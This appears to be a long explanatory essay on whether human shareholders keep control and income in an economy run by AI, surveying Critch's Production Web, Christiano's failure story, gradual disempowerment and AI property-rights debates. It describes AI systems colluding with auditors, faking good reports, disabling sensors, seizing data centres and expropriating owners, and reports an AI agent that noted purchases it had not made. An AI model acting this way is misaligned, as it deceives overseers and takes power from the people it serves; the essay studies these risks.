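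A company could instead have thousands of AI systems audit its leaders, provided the leaders didn't also control those systems. Alexander thought the idea that a plotter might wait until AI did most of the safety research required implausible assumptions about who would have which permissions. Companies can change those permissions now. Alexander's argument stays strong even with a small staff if several people who don't owe their jobs to the chief executive must approve any change to the AI's instructions, but it is weak if one administrator can make the change alone.

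### What the committee does with its power

The Oversight Committee behaves fairly well at first. It argues about the 2028 presidential election and gives both major parties equal access to its AI, partly from idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise tell the press. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this can last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back, and the committee would have to give up that power or end democracy.

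If the group's members are divided, some may go to Congress, which could then take control of the AI and later return it to the public. If the ambitious members win, they might purge the others. Some would also want to keep power because a superintelligent investigator working for the public could uncover crimes they committed to get it. The AI might also offer them a bloodless takeover with almost no risk of failure. The scenario presents both outcomes as plausible and predicts that the struggle will be over by 2030, even if outsiders can't see who won.

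Neither outcome gives control back to shareholders. If democracy wins, they influence the AI as voters, with one vote each no matter how many shares they own. Their income then depends on how heavily the government taxes the AI companies and whether it nationalises them.

### What the scenario's authors proposed next

*AI 2027* presents its slowdown ending as a forecast and does not endorse many of the actions in it. Even some of the people likely to be in such a group dislike the idea. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Amodei was uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the AI industry.

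In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan to prevent a few people from ending up in charge. Alexander, who helped write it, wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the likely result of an uncontrolled AI race was "oligarchy or extinction". Under the plan, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, jointly raise the permitted level of AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. Private companies continue to build and sell AI.

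In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo objected to "a few giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs", or by one president. He wants companies to publish their research, including the exact values they train into their systems, and to let competitors catch up. Axios' *First look* quotes him as saying they should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system. He compares this to putting an ingredient label on food, so that customers can see what they are getting and can buy something else.

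This would help the owners of a ferry company, who could check whose orders its AI followed and switch suppliers if they objected. Shareholders in the AI companies might earn less, because competition would cut prices. The plan also gives every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices, so people would depend less on owning the right shares.

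The plan gives itself, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. One reader of the announcement thought the plan overlooked a simpler possibility, that a government alarmed by the power of AI companies would take them over under the Defense Production Act, which is used in *AI 2027* to take chips from OpenBrain's rivals. Shareholders might then receive compensation, but officials would control the AI.

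## The view that competition sidelines even the owners

If a committee commands the most powerful AI systems, some people are still in control. But some researchers think competition between firms, and between countries, could eventually take power away from every human, including founders, officials and shareholders, without a coup or anyone wanting it to happen. Their best-known scenario starts with office software.

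### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, technology companies begin selling "management assistants", programs that study a firm's cash flow, work and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff. Companies that use it outperform their rivals, so the rivals adopt it too, and in some firms it takes over the chief executive's job. Another version learns to write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, programs and robots replace nearly all the workers at the leading firms, and those workers leave with generous retirement packages.

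In Critch's scenario, the automated firms trade mostly with one another because they can agree deals faster than firms that have to wait for a person. Together they cover materials, property, construction, power and manufacturing, so in time they can keep producing without buying anything from outside the group. Scott Alexander thought such a closed loop could form only by accident. Critch's firms don't plan it either, but each helps to create it by choosing the quickest supplier.

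At first the public benefits because goods become extremely cheap. Regulators try to find out how the firms do it, but the firms have stopped using banks and pay each other in digital currencies, so audits reveal little. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts don't help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices. By the time people agree that the firms' aims threaten them, they depend on the factories for their basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer have any reason to please people, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

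Critch wrote variations that all end the same way, to show how little the details matter. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the firms spend their money. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch calls a process like this, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step, a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Similarly, if one company slowed down to consult its owners, the rest of the economy would carry on without it.

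Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, but gave the firms different aims. Each firm in the original roughly maximises production, whereas in the later version its AI systems learn to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status by imitating human business leaders. This makes the neglect of shareholders more plausible, because expanding a firm at its owners' expense is a familiar agency cost of human executives, and a system trained to copy them could do the same. The ending is also less certain. People might manage to shut the firms down and then endure decades of hardship, might have to fight them, or might die before they could organise.

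### Why would a loyal AI stop paying its owners?

Neither version explains how the shareholders stop receiving their profits. In the comments below the original post, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, asked Critch which decision turns a company against its owners. He argued that if the AI running each firm had intent alignment towards the shareholders, it would still automate everything and trade with other automated firms to make money. But it would then ask the shareholders what to do with its large profit. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it had to secure electricity for its factories. If it saw a disaster coming, it would tell the board.

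Critch answered that no single decision sidelined the owners, and that the boards brought the change on themselves. In this scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the directors regularly and they correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may also make difficult.

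A made-up example with two ferry companies shows how competition can lead boards to give up control. If both boards keep meeting their AI chief executives, each company earns $10 million a year. If only one board stops, its company earns $14 million and the other earns $3 million. If both stop, each company earns $8 million. Each board's company earns more if it stops, whatever the other board does, so both stop and end up with less money and less control than they had before. A regulator could prevent this by making the meetings compulsory. Boards could also keep holding the meetings if doing so put their companies only slightly behind.

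Critch also objected to treating an AI system as either aligned or not, preferring to think of alignment as a matter of degree. He warned that a degree of alignment very close to one is still less than one, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. An AI chief executive making 500,000 decisions a month would make a million in two months. However, as with Alexander's long chain of companies, the errors might not all compound.

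Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI misaligned if it keeps its board content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants. An AI that takes your property and won't give it back when you ask, he argued, is not working for you. If only constant supervision would have prevented this, he thought the AI was at fault and alignment research was the way to fix it.

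He also questioned how firms could come to treat production as a shared goal. Critch suggested that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might cooperate so well that they overwhelmed the societies they came from. Christiano responded with the example of the American and Chinese widget industries. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, while one that sold them at a good price would prosper, and its American owners would also want it to sell them. So competition should favour firms that guard their own profits. They also disagreed about whether firms that pay their owners must lose out to firms that reinvest everything.

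This disagreement is partly about words, since both men describe a board whose AI does things the board would not have approved. Another participant in the discussion drew a more useful distinction based on how much work it takes to bring the AI back into line. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI was nearly right, and competition caused the problem by making even two days seem too long. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly wrong from the start.

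Some instructions also need less supervision than others. Directors can't review every fuel contract, but they can give a standing order to pay out half the profits and to stop expanding if the shareholders vote for it. Such an order hardly slows a company down. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Critch's explanation therefore explains the loss of day-to-day control better than the loss of dividends. Dividends would stop only if the AI ignored the order, the company couldn't afford to pay them, or the accounts were false.

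### When the reports stay good

Christiano's own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is about false accounts. AI systems design factories, make investments and audit companies. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment plan, so they judge the results. They can see that companies pay their shareholders, that customers like the products and that their own account balances go up.

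The early failures are embarrassing but easy to fix. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. The AI running a factory colludes with the auditors, and the company reports excellent quarterly results with no revenue behind them. Engineers respond by penalising the systems whenever later evidence exposes a trick. They also have other systems audit the auditors, and they install so many cameras that nobody could tamper with them all unnoticed. These measures work, and for years an AI system can most easily avoid a bad report by not causing a problem.

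In this scenario, the AI systems learn to prevent bad reports, which is slightly different from preventing bad events. As the economy speeds up, machines take over building the cameras, the communication lines and the audits. Human chief executives can still talk as if they understand their companies, because AI assistants write their talking points. Someone who wants to know whether a factory is making widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system. In the end the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the records with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who might interfere.

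A shareholder in this world would have little warning that she was losing control, because her income would not show whether she had power over the company or was only lucky. The gains are real in the story, where people get beautiful new homes and better products, and a dividend is harder to fake than a quarterly report because she can spend it.

Christiano wrote that the story differed from what he expected in three ways. Alignment was harder, society handled AI more competently, and the outcome was worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also assumed that the world would go from slightly strange to changing beyond recognition in about three years, and thought that a slower pace would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He told readers who asked that all the machines in the story were misaligned.

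One reviewer wrote that Critch's and Christiano's stories are plausible only if AI systems don't quite serve their users and people also fail to coordinate. Critch agreed, but he and Christiano still differed about which of these two failures researchers should work on.

### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought governments would prevent the coordination failure. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could force everyone to slow down. Governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would tell them that unregulated competition was about to kill everybody, including the leaders. The leaders would then have the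 same reason to bargain as they have had to avoid nuclear war, and their countries could afford expensive safety rules while staying ahead of smaller ones.

Shulman concluded that most of the danger in Critch's stories would disappear if AI systems tried to help their users and didn't deceive or murder them. He made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before the great powers can stop them. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance to two or more societies gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance to a single takeover of the world. Another commenter suggested that an adviser could be honest and still be wrong. Generals might trust an AI system because it was excellent at most things, without noticing that it was bad at bargaining. It might then lead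 them into a war that neither side wanted. Shulman thought that an AI system powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger.

Shulman's argument is strong where the threat is extinction, because extinction would kill presidents too. It is a weaker reason to expect shareholders to keep control, because a president loses nothing when a pension fund's votes stop mattering. Governments have also been far better at avoiding nuclear war than at limiting climate change, where the harm builds slowly and no country gains much by acting first. The decline of shareholders would be more like climate change. Even if governments did step in, they would hold control instead of the owners.

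Critch is right about the owners only if companies gain a lot by dropping oversight, their AI systems are bad at judging what the owners would have wanted, and governments let the race continue. Christiano and Shulman's view requires developers to produce AI systems that look after people's interests without constant supervision before companies hand over control. Shareholders, such as pension funds, also need the systems to work for them, because an AI that does what the executives want will meet Christiano's definition of alignment but may do nothing for shareholders.

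### Staying rich but steering less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the argument from companies to governments and culture. They claim an economy serves people mainly because it needs them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies produce coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with, and they treat people tolerably because they need someone to grow, ship and serve it. Strikes and boycotts give people some deliberate influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it. AI systems that replaced human labour would remove that dependence.

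In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but they direct less and less of what the economy does, so shareholders become owners in name only. Suppose that people now spend $80 trillion a year in a $100 trillion economy. If their spending triples to $240 trillion while the economy grows to $10,000 trillion, they are richer, but their spending has fallen from 80% of the economy to 2.4%. Most of the rest might go to huge computing centres whose calculations have nothing to do with anyone's needs.

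In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is enormous. AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making products for humans because other customers pay more. Virtual entertainment might be almost free while food becomes a luxury. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

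Higher prices for land and energy hurt buyers but enrich owners. If an AI-run firm offers a family ten times the old price of its field, the family can sell the field or rent it out and buy food with the money. Owners as a group would face absolute disempowerment only if they had already sold the scarce resources, held the wrong assets or lost the power to enforce their ownership. Tenants and people with no savings would be in danger much sooner.

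Kulveit and colleagues don't think owners or anyone else can count on the state either. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less need to keep its citizens productive or content, as some oil-rich states have shown. If it then pays everybody an income, it gains power over people who have no other source of money. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Because of these links, Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one part of society to spread to the others, and write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

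### Can owners buy into the new economy?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owners will be able to diversify widely enough to protect themselves from holding the wrong assets. He argues that economic revolutions create new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways in the Industrial Revolution, and that people with old wealth can fail to acquire them, as many landowning aristocrats did. The new capital this time might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet.

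An index fund, which buys shares in a list of companies, mostly holds firms that are already large. No fund today owns shares in every start-up. An ordinary saver may own a few indirectly, if her pension fund invests in a venture capital fund, but she pays fees at each stage and has no say. The best new firms may not need her money. A founder who starts with one small, very profitable factory can use its earnings to build the next without selling any shares.

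Suppose the established companies are worth $100 trillion and grow by 3% a year, while the new ones are worth $1 trillion and grow by 50%. After 12 years the old companies are worth about $143 trillion and the new ones about $130 trillion. An investor who owns 1% of every old company and nothing else is 43% richer, but her share of the total has dropped from 0.99% to 0.52%, and after another five years it is about 0.14%.

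This would leave her with less influence, but it would not by itself sideline humanity. If human founders own the new companies, wealth has only moved from one group of people to another. Millidge's larger conclusion depends on AI systems building up capital of their own, and he expects some of the value people create with these systems to end up with the systems themselves. Investors may also keep up better than he fears. Philip Trammell expects it to become easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole market. One reader pointed out that if alignment worked well, people would own AI entrepreneurs and advisers dedicated to making them richer, which no aristocrat had. Millidge thinks many people would live far better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

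### Later objections to *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once their work has no economic value. But it predicts that power would pass to capital owners, executives and officials, and argues that there is little reason to think they would lose it too unless their AI systems were misaligned. On this account, the future looks more like rule by a narrow elite than like the Production Web.

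In a separate online discussion, a critic expected the owners of capital to remain human and to know what their AI systems were doing. One of the paper's authors replied that he had very little sense of what the companies he held stock in were doing, and that a lot of the economic harm would come from competition between companies. A chief executive who noticed her company doing something bad to stay competitive could stop it at her own company, but her rivals would carry on. The author also doubted the critic's assumption that AI systems would not get strong rights, because in practice competition would push people to let them make more and more decisions.

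The critic agreed that investors know little about their companies, but said they still buy shares happily because the companies generally make them money. He expected AI-run companies to do the same. He asked for a believable story in which shareholders lose their purchasing power and no politician wins an election by promising to stop it. The author had explained why owners might be unable to steer the economy, but said much less about why their dividends would stop.

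The economist Tyler Cowen expected many different people to own AI systems, with plenty of checks and balances between them. Mowshowitz replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people would choose to give up control of their AI systems. He argued that someone with a goal does best by giving an AI system that goal and some resources and then leaving it alone, because anyone who keeps interfering loses to someone who doesn't. His argument doesn't require the AI systems to disobey their instructions or conspire with each other.

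His argument explains well why owners might give up control rights, but owners have less reason to give up cash-flow rights. A woman who lets an AI system run her ferry company without interruption probably still wants the profits. People sometimes give money away permanently to serve a purpose, as when they endow a charity that will outlive them, and an AI system might end up running many such endowments. But people investing for retirement would have no reason to give away their savings.

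A more hopeful reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that the economy may become so large that people need only a tiny fraction of it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that even a tiny fraction is unsafe if an AI wants the same land and energy and neither needs people nor cares about them. People can rely on keeping the share they need only while the AI would lose more by fighting them and doing without them than it would gain by taking that share. Suppose that people need 2% of all resources. If the AI would lose 1% by doing without them and another 3% by fighting them, it does better to leave them alone. If the two losses shrink to 0.5% each, it gains by taking everything. The argument does not apply to an AI that cares about its owners, so it does not answer Christiano's question about loyal AI systems.

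Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that stories of gradual decline leave out how people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback described by Kulveit and colleagues only makes matters worse, as if nobody would organise against it. He gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. People who expect AI to take their livelihoods may likewise strike, protest or elect a government that restricts it long before it could take them. Shareholders, who have money and lawyers, would be well placed to join them. Jedlička doesn't promise that the resistance would succeed, and he warns that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI. Resistance would have the best chance while companies still need workers and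 governments still need the taxes those workers pay.

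## Whether property rights survive when owners are no longer needed

Once an AI-run firm has all the money and machines it needs, its shareholders contribute nothing to its work. Their claim to the profits then depends on a record of who owns what, and on courts and police who will enforce it. Some writers think such claims would soon become worthless.

### Why a title might stop working

The essay that began the online discussion about owning galaxies argues that every property right depends on somebody's power to enforce it. Land titles and share registers are entries in databases, and powerful people already ignore them when convenient. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligent AI would have a far greater advantage and, according to the essay, no reason to hand the universe to a weaker species that might later replace it. A board's legal right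 to dismiss a chief executive would be just as weak if the AI obeyed only him.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson found odd the idea that AI could learn to do every job yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025. He thought it more realistic that people would lose control of such a system. If the world moved towards abundance, he expected people's ideas about property to change considerably.

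In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz similarly objected that Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes everyone will respect property claims forever and at any scale, up to whole galaxies. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, as saying that one might as well write "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and wave it at the sea.

These writers are right that property titles rest on force, but most owners have never had any force of their own. An 80-year-old who couldn't fight off a strong burglar keeps her flat because the police would take her side. Whether shareholders keep their property therefore also depends on what those who command the force want, and on whether they could agree to stop protecting them. Thompson's objection is mainly an intuition that very capable systems won't stay obedient. Whether they do depends on how well developers align them.

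### Seizure, bad bargains and redistribution

An AI system could seize people's property if it were willing to break the law and strong enough to get away with it, or if it took orders from people who were.

Owners could also lose everything without anybody breaking the law. The galaxies essay suggests that an advanced AI could persuade people to sign their property away in contracts that a court would uphold. Many slightly unfavorable contracts would be enough. If an owner trades half of her wealth every year and loses 4% of what she trades, she loses 2% of her wealth a year, and without other income half of it is gone in about 35 years. She could protect herself by trading rarely, or by having her own AI negotiate for her, as long as it was loyal to her and about as skilled as the other side's. Judges can cancel a contract when one party has deceived the other, but they would struggle to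 spot the deception in a deal they couldn't understand.

A well-meaning AI or government might instead redistribute the property. The essay argues that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. Mowshowitz expects that if voters still had control, they would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes. Alexander thinks an AI might redistribute everything on its own initiative, but he notes that this would be very hard to achieve and that companies have no reason to try.

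Most people would gain from redistribution, since the poorer half of American households own hardly any shares. But large shareholders would lose income and control.

### Would AI systems defend a law they share with people?

*Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 Overcoming Bias post by the economist Robin Hanson, compares people in a robot economy to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they want low prices and neighbours who won't rob them, and they needn't care much about their neighbours' other values. Hanson thought people could live comfortably among vastly more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves.

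In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, AI researcher Katja Grace tries to work out why a shared law would hold. She treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. Anyone who wants the group to rob a minority has to recruit a majority in secret, and any recruit may report the plot. Even if the plot succeeds, it shows everyone that robbing minorities works, and many of the plotters could belong to the next minority. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both might restrain AI systems.

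Guive Assadi of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems should own property. He gives the example of Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would then trust property rights anywhere. If AI systems owned property, he thinks, they would have the same reason to leave other people's alone. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but Assadi says theirs assumes AI systems will still want to buy human labour. He thinks his would protect owners who do no work.

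Whether this deterrent works depends on how much there is to steal. In a made-up example, AI systems own $60 trillion and people own $40 trillion. If the AI systems take everything and divide it in proportion to what they already have, a system with $60 billion ends up with $100 billion. But the theft sets a precedent that creates a 10% chance of others later taking all of this system's wealth. Its expected wealth is then $90 billion, so it still gains by joining in. If people instead own only $1 trillion of the $100 trillion, a system with $99 billion would gain just $1 billion from the theft. The same 10% risk would reduce its expected wealth to $90 billion, so it would do better by obeying the law.

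More generally, if people own a fraction h of all wealth and the robbery adds a probability p of later losing everything, the robbery pays when

h > p

The formula leaves out the cost of fighting and any damage to the economy, both of which would make robbery less attractive. It still counts against the view that owners stay rich, because it implies that the more people own, the more tempting it is to rob them. Mowshowitz thinks that if people don't lose their wealth fast enough by other means, AI systems may well expropriate it while respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

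Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised another objection in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, so a system that still did useful work would have no reason to fear being next. Assadi replied that progress would eventually make every system obsolete, and each would want to keep its savings after that. He also asked why engineers, if they could keep upgrading old systems, couldn't upgrade people too. Filan thought AI systems would probably be easier to upgrade, since engineers can record their training data and inspect their workings.

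Assadi's reply works only for AI systems that care what happens to them after they become obsolete. A system content to pass its assets to its successor would have no retirement to protect. Developers may well prefer such systems, because one that wants to retire is less useful to them.

A further weakness, according to Grace, is that robbers can coordinate more easily when an obvious line separates them from their victims, and the line between humans and AI systems is very obvious. That line would also let the AI systems treat the robbery as a special case, so they would worry less about being next. She thought people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human–robot mixtures, and she warned against giving humans and robots separate laws. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly recommended that people and robots live intermingled and use the same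 institutions.

Shares could help make human and AI property harder to separate. If people and AI systems held the same class of shares in a ferry company, its managers could not cast doubt on the share register without worrying the AI holders too. The firms in the Production Web make the two easier to separate when they abandon the banks and pay each other in their own currencies.

None of this would restrain a single AI stronger than everyone else combined, because it would need no allies. Assadi thinks such a system could emerge if AI began improving its own software at an accelerating rate. He gives that a 5–10% chance.

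### People who already live without working

Retired people already live on what other people produce, and companies keep paying dividends to shareholders who have left their jobs. Younger people don't take retirees' savings, though they could by force or by vote.

Part of the reason the elderly are safe fits Hanson's argument, because workers expect to grow old and want their own savings protected. But workers also love their parents, and retired people vote. An AI system might have no equivalent of any of these reasons. Grace therefore thought the safety of the elderly was poor evidence that law alone protects the weak. She thought it more useful to look at people whom most citizens wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She had not researched this extensively, but her impression was that societies treat some of these groups terribly, though usually better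 than they would without law.

At first, shareholders who live off AI-run firms would resemble today's retirees, while people still ran the courts and elected the government. The resemblance would weaken as AI systems took over those roles.

### Would anyone have time to change the rules?

In his reply to the galaxies essay, Alexander expects AI to advance from a good remote worker to a superintelligence so quickly that developers will have little time to rethink its instructions. The existing instructions, including the rule to obey national law, would probably carry over, and money would keep its value because nobody had replaced the system that gives it value. A revolution would be no easier during this transition than it is now, and the people running governments and AI companies would be rich enough to oppose one. This argument doesn't depend on AI systems fearing one another. Alexander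 defends the scenario only as one worth considering, and he says that if the AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything".

Property rights might survive the transition because it happens too fast for anyone to change them, but that speed wouldn't protect them afterwards, when officials with superintelligent advisers could take time to reconsider the whole system. One participant in the discussion added that coups happen from time to time, and that far more events would happen each year with AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people.

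Another participant described a way for shareholdings to survive even if the law no longer mattered. A board that commanded a superintelligence might divide the benefits among the company's shareholders, because they had elected the board and this would be close to its legal duty. He put the chance of this at 1–2%. His critic thought people who had conspired to take over the world would be more likely to divide it equally among themselves than to enrich large shareholders who had taken no part.

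### What happened to landed aristocrats

Millidge's comparison with the Industrial Revolution shows how old owners can lose their dominance even when their legal titles mostly survive. Aristocrats went into it controlling politics and owning most of the land, then the main form of capital. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a rent that took nearly everything a tenant produced beyond his needs. They could not do the same to a factory owner because they didn't know how much his factory would earn. Millidge argues that within 100 to 200 years aristocrats had become minor players at best, in many countries without violence.

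Sweden is a good place to test this because an official register has listed its noble families since 1626. *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) uses inventories of the property nobles left when they died, with more than 200 for each of four years. The table leaves out 1800 because that year's sample included unusually few high-ranking nobles, and Bengtsson and colleagues considered the figure for the nobles' share of wealth unreliable.

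| | 1750 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobles' share of private wealth | 29% | 10% | 5% |
| Bourgeoisie's share of private wealth | 20% | 31% | 57% |
| Average noble's wealth, as a multiple of the average Swede's | 60 | 29 | 19 |
| Nobles in the sample who were poorer than the average Swede | 22 of 209 | 83 of 229 | 91 of 227 |

The nobles' share of wealth fell by more than 80%, as Millidge's argument would predict. But they made up only about 0.3% of the population in 1900, so their remaining 5% share still made the average noble very rich. The richest tenth of nobles increased their share of all noble wealth from 70% in 1750 to 82% in 1900, while many others became poorer than the average Swede.

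Millidge's explanation, that nobles declined because they failed to buy the new kinds of capital, fits this divergence less well. It implies that those who stayed in land should have done worst, but counts and barons raised the share of their wealth in rural property from 37% to 69% and moved further ahead of the lower nobility, who had shifted from land into loans, shares and other investments. Swedish land prices rose about nineteenfold between 1800 and 1900, while consumer prices roughly tripled. Bengtsson and colleagues suggest that lower nobles bought other investments because they could not buy the large, profitable estates. An old asset can still make its owners rich if the new economy needs more of it than anyone can supply. In an AI-run economy, that asset might again be land, or it might be sources of energy.

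British peers kept their wealth for longer. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used probate records, which list the value of what people leave when they die. They found that the decline began only after the First World War, decades after the farming depression that historians usually blame, and that peers' wealth rose and fell with that of the rich in general rather than with the price of farmland. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% by the early 1980s. Meanwhile, the top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% in 1920 and reached 80% by 1950.

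According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, which summarises the research, peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money to about £5 million. Some of that fall probably reflects tax avoidance, because probate values leave out wealth in family trusts and gifts made before death. The British experience therefore looks more like a state redistributing wealth than a new kind of owner taking it.

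Critics of Millidge object that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. There is evidence for this, since old noble families still accounted for 31 of Sweden's 50 largest owners of arable land in the early twenty-first century. One reader replied that today's peers are a small remnant of a landowning class that once made up perhaps 1% of Europe's population, and that most of its descendants no longer live off rents. Both can be right. An aristocrat in 1750 could reasonably have expected some families like his to be rich in 1900, but he could not reasonably have expected his own to be one of them.

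The comparison is encouraging for human owners in one respect. Industrialists had good reason not to abolish property, because they owned a lot of it themselves and relied on the same courts as the nobles. The two groups also mixed. Commoners who had married nobles made up 12% of the Swedish sample in 1750 and 23% in 1900, the kind of blurred boundary Grace recommends. But AI systems can't marry into their owners' families, and they could overtake their owners much faster than the industrialists overtook the nobles, leaving less time to adjust.

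### Two expropriations

Russia under the Bolsheviks provides some evidence for Assadi's claim that expropriation ruins an economy. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized peasants' produce and eliminated private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. The First World War and the civil war caused some of this damage, so the effect of the policy itself was smaller.

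The Bolsheviks did not expect ruin, so the prospect of it did not deter them. Trotsky recalled Lenin predicting that within half a year Russia would be "the greatest state in the world". A superintelligent AI would presumably make better forecasts, but it might correctly forecast that robbing shareholders would do little economic harm, because shareholders in a fully automated firm have no work to withhold. The Bolsheviks took property from people whose work they needed, and a peasant who expects soldiers to take his harvest plants less. A society can also restore property rights without giving the old owners their property back. Lenin allowed some private business again in 1921, but he did not return the large factories to their former owners.

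The United States took the Cherokees' land while leaving its own system of property rights intact. Thomas Jefferson's government had encouraged Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and the Cherokees did so successfully. They also had treaties with the United States. Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the American point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers, which made the wars against them worse.

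But the settlers kept trusting their own land titles. They could treat the Cherokees as a separate case, so the removal did not make them fear that they would be next. Grace feared that an obvious dividing line would allow this. The Cherokees had adapted to the new economy and relied on a stronger party to keep its promises, as the shareholders of an AI-run firm would. But, unlike shareholders, they were a separate nation, protected mainly by treaties rather than by laws that the settlers also needed.

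Conquerors have sometimes let owners keep some of their property. Assadi points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. They were in roughly the position of nominal owners, holding estates in a country that Britain governed.

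## Whether boards, auditors and owners can understand an AI-run company

A court can enforce a shareholder's rights only after someone notices that the company has violated them. Owners therefore depend on a firm's legibility, which is how well the people entitled to oversee it can understand and check what it does. In the Production Web scenario, even the directors can't tell whose interests their companies serve. AI has not yet run a large company, but company law, audit practice and a series of small AI-run shops give some idea of where oversight would fail first.

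### Records, judgement and time

Suppose an AI-run ferry company pays a new fuel supplier $400,000 in advance at 2 a.m. To stop a bad payment, an overseer needs a record that links the money to a contract and to the reason for choosing that supplier. She also has to know enough about fuel to see that the price is odd, and she has to see the record before the money leaves or while the company can still get it back. She needs all three, because even a complete log is little use to a board that reads it three weeks too late or can't tell a good fuel contract from a bad one.

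A company can give people time to check large payments by setting its payment software to hold anything above, say, $100,000 until a person approves it. This works only if few payments exceed the limit. Someone who has to approve hundreds a day will probably approve most of them without reading them.

### From the log to the annual report

A fuel payment is first recorded in a transaction log. Accounting software combines it with other transactions to produce the accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. Management summarises the business for the board, and the company reports to its shareholders. Each step relies on the one before and leaves out some of the detail.

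An AI agent's log may be wrong. In 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, had one of its AI agents buy supplies for a conference while about 25 journalists sent it requests. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent lost track of several orders and noted that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. Anyone reading its notes before that night would have thought the job was done.

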